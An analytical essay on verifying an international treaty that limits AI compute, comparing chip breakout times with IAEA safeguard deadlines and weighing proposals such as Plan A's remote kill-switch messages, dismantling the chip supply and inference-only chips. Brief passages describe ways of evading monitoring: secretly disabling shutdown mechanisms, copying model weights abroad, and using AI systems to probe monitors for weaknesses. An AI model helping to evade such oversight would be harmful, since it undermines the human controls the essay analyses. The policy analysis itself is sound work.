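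For a cluster that can break out in three days, the sum is 3 − 5 − 25 = −27 days, so no schedule of visits is frequent enough. Continuous monitoring could cut detection to hours, but a response that takes 25 days would still come about 22 days too late. A treaty therefore needs a much faster response as well, or a longer breakout time.

The next table applies the same 5 and 25 days to 100,000 chips and a job of 10²⁵ FLOP, using the shortest restart estimates from the previous section.

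| Condition of the chips | Shortest breakout time | Longest gap between visits |
|---|---|---|
| Doing permitted work | 3 days | None |
| Powered, unused | 3 days | None |
| Installed, unpowered | 10 days | None |
| In storage, hall ready | 24 days | None |
| In storage, no hall ready | 93 days | 63 days |

Governments could gain time by agreeing in advance how they would respond. If they cut their response time from 25 days to 10, inspectors could check stored chips every nine days, even if a hall were ready for the chips.

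### The IAEA's deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with the materials that a state could turn into a weapon fastest. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary sets timeliness goals, which are target detection times that determine how often inspectors check each kind of material. The agency may allow itself more time if a state has an Additional Protocol and the agency has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

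| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency's detection goals follow this principle fairly well except for metal. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish making components ten days later, about twenty days before the next inspection. Even if the two times matched exactly, inspectors could arrive just as the components were ready, leaving no time to respond.

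If governments need 25 days to respond and inspectors need 5 for analysis, all four goals are too long for the fastest conversion in their row. Low-enriched uranium would need a check every 60 days instead of once a year. This comparison makes the goals look a little worse than they are, because conversion time leaves out transporting the material and assembling the bomb, and the IAEA assumes that the workshops already exist, which is probably untrue of most states. Seals and cameras can also give warning between visits.

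States without nuclear weapons rarely hold much plutonium metal, so most of them cannot take the fastest route to a bomb. The 2015 deal with Iran also relied on keeping material scarce, by limiting Iran's stock of enriched uranium. By contrast, AI chips that could finish a forbidden job in days are common and valuable, so a treaty could make them scarce only by getting their owners to give them up.

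### What constant monitoring gives away

Visits every thirty days produce about twelve reports a year, while hourly monitoring produces 8,760. A host has good reason to worry about what a rival could learn from that many.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Even regular reports of total chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Outage records could show how reliable a country's computing is in a crisis. A rival could combine this data with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, then analyse it again years later with better AI. The host therefore has to consider what its data might reveal to future AI systems.

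Daley describes a loop that follows from this. The host fears spying, so it restricts the data. The inspecting party is then less certain that the host is complying, and opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Better AI speeds up the loop because it helps the inspecting party learn more from the data and helps a cheating host hide its work.

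In the nuclear test ban talks, opponents of a complete ban used a real technical doubt to argue against it. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents assumed that this would be easy and treated any remaining chance of evading detection as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other signs. Opponents of a computing treaty could likewise treat every imaginable way to hide a training run as proof that verification is impossible.

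Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring equipment should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the host should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. He also wants an agreed panel to test possible ways of cheating, so that opponents find it harder to invent a new technical objection each time an agreement is close.

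The loop is plausible, though Daley does not try to measure its strength. It does not always prevent agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to inspect each other's missile sites. Early experiments could weaken the loop. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that research and policy changes now can reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements. The Institute for Progress recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which would let both sides measure leaks without exposing a working laboratory. Test-ban scientists spent two decades on joint experiments of this kind, and Daley thinks there will not be that much time for AI.

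### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that reacts quickly will sometimes raise false alarms. When the IAEA tests whether material is missing from a plant's accounts, it usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less to limit the number of investigations. It uses 90% for a "high" chance of detecting a real loss and 20% for a "low" one.

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for an annual test, since a hundred honest plants would produce about five false alarms a year. Testing one honest cluster every hour with the same false-alarm rate would produce about 438 a year. Reducing that to one a year would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%.

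Even one false alarm a year is too many if the response is an air strike. Suppose a site has a 1% chance of a violation in any year and the monitor would detect 90% of violations. With one false alarm a year, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

Inspectors could count an alarm only when two different instruments agree. If each gives a false alarm in one hour out of every thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm in the same hour about once in 114 years. But inspectors would also miss more real violations. If each instrument catches 90% of violations, both will catch the same violation only 81% of the time. The errors might also be related, since one power cut could upset both instruments.

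The IAEA treats a broken seal or a refused visit as a possible anomaly, which inspectors have to resolve before they draw a conclusion. FDD (2017) notes that missing one of the agency's inspection goals at a plant is not by itself evidence that the state has diverted material. Investigations like these can take weeks, so if a cluster can break out in three days, governments would have to act before they were sure.

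The first response should therefore be reversible. Stopping a 100-megawatt data centre for a day would cost its owner about $1.4 million, based on the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of the cost of delay. Destroying its 83,000 chips would cost about $2.6 billion at the price MIRI gives. Daley recommends a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity, followed by escalating penalties such as extra inspections or loss of market access.

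### Keeping the chips running under Plan A

Governments could leave the chips running and make detection and response very fast. The AI Futures Project takes this approach in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI systems would otherwise have taken over AI research completely. They delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and companies in many countries train models in data centres that both sides can inspect.

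Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a plan that would put nearly all American data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the rival could easily destroy them. The chips would eventually contain software that lets either government stop them. They would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government. If China detected an American violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

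In theory, this mechanism passes the timeliness test. If monitors detect a violation within a day and the chips need a new message every hour, the chips would stop after about 25 hours, almost two days before a three-day job finished. But if the host had secretly disabled the mechanism, the rival would have to attack before the job finished.

The best argument for Plan A is that a complete stop might not last. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, while the Iran deal barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement collapsed after a long pause and nobody had used the time, the race would resume with the same dangers. Under Plan A, companies would develop AI as capable as the best human experts by the mid-2030s, then use it, under guard, to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. People would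 also benefit economically along the way. As Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's writers, put it in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, "We’re not exactly de-growthers". Those benefits might help keep the deal popular.

A large legal stock of chips would also make hidden chips less useful. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be less than 0.5% of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and its share would shrink as the stock grew. Monitoring might be fairly cheap too, since Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

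But the monitoring technology isn't ready. According to Astral Codex Ten, it should be ready in one to two years. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that today's technology is not enough to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. Both could be right, but governments that needed a deal this year could not use Plan A's methods.

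Other critics doubt the plan's politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project's plan explains in detail how governments would see and destroy each other's computing power but contains no real procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap, because someone would have to decide quickly whether an alarm was genuine. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that making data centres easy to destroy does not necessarily make the deal stable. He adds that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests. Astral Codex Ten says other countries would receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the new wealth. That might persuade some of them, though a host country would also become a likely target.

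### The dry-tinder objection

Forethought, a research organisation, worries about what would happen if Plan A failed after several years. It compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood that people stack inside a city while trying to control a fire. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and improve their successors faster and faster.

Under Plan A, governments hold back improvements in software from about 2030 but let companies keep adding chips. Forethought calculates from the plan's own figures that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take

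365 ÷ 5² ≈ 15 days in 2033, and 365 ÷ 5⁴ ≈ 14 hours in 2040.

The stock of banned software would grow too. Companies would have to publish new methods even when governments forbade their use, so a cheating country could apply years of banned improvements at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try this.

These times are speculative, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion and they assume that the factor of five holds across a ten-thousandfold increase. But the objection also holds with less extreme numbers. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the explosion would take about three months in 2033 and 23 days in 2040, so governments that needed 25 days to respond would still be too late in 2040.

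Plan A relies on the threat of destruction to prevent this, and Forethought gives three reasons to doubt the threat. Detecting the cheating might take days, especially if the cheating country used millions of AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. The country could copy its model's weights elsewhere before anyone attacked. Destroying the data centres might also take days if troops flew in to defend them.

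The third doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side avoids attacking because it expects retaliation. If the United States broke the AI deal, the same fear would discourage China from enforcing it by destroying American data centres, since China would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which might by then make up most of the physical economy.

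Idle chips make this problem worse. Plan A lets countries keep some chips in cold storage, where the threat cannot reach them. By Forethought's figures, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%, but their shares of the stored chips would be 80% and 8%. If both sides destroyed all their other chips, the American advantage would rise from about 2:1 to 10:1. China would therefore have a strong reason not to carry out its threat, and the United States would know it. The parties should include stored chips in the balance they negotiate, as well as in the inspectors' inventory.

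One of Forethought's proposed fixes is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval after a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but nobody could stop a strike that followed a false alarm. Automatically withholding the "continue" messages seems much safer, because governments could restart the chips after a mistake.

Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A and accepts that its criticism of the plan matters less to people who think the present course will almost certainly end in disaster. If an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were 10% and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A's extra chips could create a new danger.

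### Dismantling the chips and the factories

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A asked why governments that could agree to such a deal would not dismantle the supply of computing power. Under the reader's proposal, they would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them, the machines that print the finest circuits and the equipment needed to make those machines. They would also split up the teams of experts. The reader estimated that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

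Dismantling would give inspectors a lot of time. If breakout took ten years, annual visits to former chip factories would be ample, and governments would have years to revive the agreement if it collapsed. The reader also thinks officials can control physical machines better than they can control ideas. Under Plan A, regulators would have to notice when a foreign company's new method made its models slightly more capable, then persuade busy leaders to object. The reader doubts that this would slow progress by more than a factor of two.

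One of Plan A's writers replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly about hidden chips. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would matter little under Plan A but might be the largest in the world after a general dismantling. Its owners could improve their software for ten years while everyone else had almost no chips to catch up with.

The reader put the chance that spies would find such a project at over 70%, and expected other governments to bomb it. A secret AI would also have no robot factories or large data centres to take over. The reader added that most chips probably break after about five years of use. That may limit a cluster that runs all the time, but chips kept switched off in dry storage could last much longer, so inspectors should not rely on wear to disable them. Another commenter argued that fear of AI would not stop the two governments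 from cheating, because each could gain power by slightly exceeding whatever limit they had set.

Dismantling would also cost much more. The reader guessed that the loss would be at most twice that of Plan A, but another participant replied that delaying very fast growth for a century should cost far more than twice as much as a ten-year delay. This objection is sound if AI would bring such growth. The reader later made a better argument, that the stock market would fall sharply when governments announced either plan. It is better because that first shock may be the hardest political obstacle.

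### Fewer chips, or chips that cannot train

Governments could also stop adding computing power without destroying what they have. Forethought suggests banning new chips and chip factories at first, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. A commenter on Plan A proposed something similar and thought heavy restrictions on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Better software is easier to steal than a data centre, so secret projects might benefit from it. It might also lead to models that reason in numbers people cannot read, whereas developers with plenty of chips could use larger models that reason in words. Forethought says it does not know which route is safer.

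Another proposal would make chips slower to convert to forbidden work. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers stop making chips that can train leading models, possibly for ten years. Manufacturers would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but lack some of the operations that training needs. A host with only these chips would have to obtain different hardware before it could begin training, because switching programs would not be enough.

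Millions of chips that can train models already exist, so governments would also have to monitor, store or destroy those. An inference-only chip could still run a dangerous model trained earlier. Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that the chips could be restricted to approved models. This would help if the restriction withstood tampering by a state with physical control of the chips, and inspectors would have to test that.

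Forethought's strongest argument for starting with fewer chips is that this choice is easier to reverse. Governments can allow more chips later if monitoring works well, but if they expand rapidly first and monitoring fails, they will have to persuade owners to give up machines on which much of the economy may depend. Storing chips under seal offers a similar advantage without destroying any, since owners could have them running again within weeks of a decision to release them.
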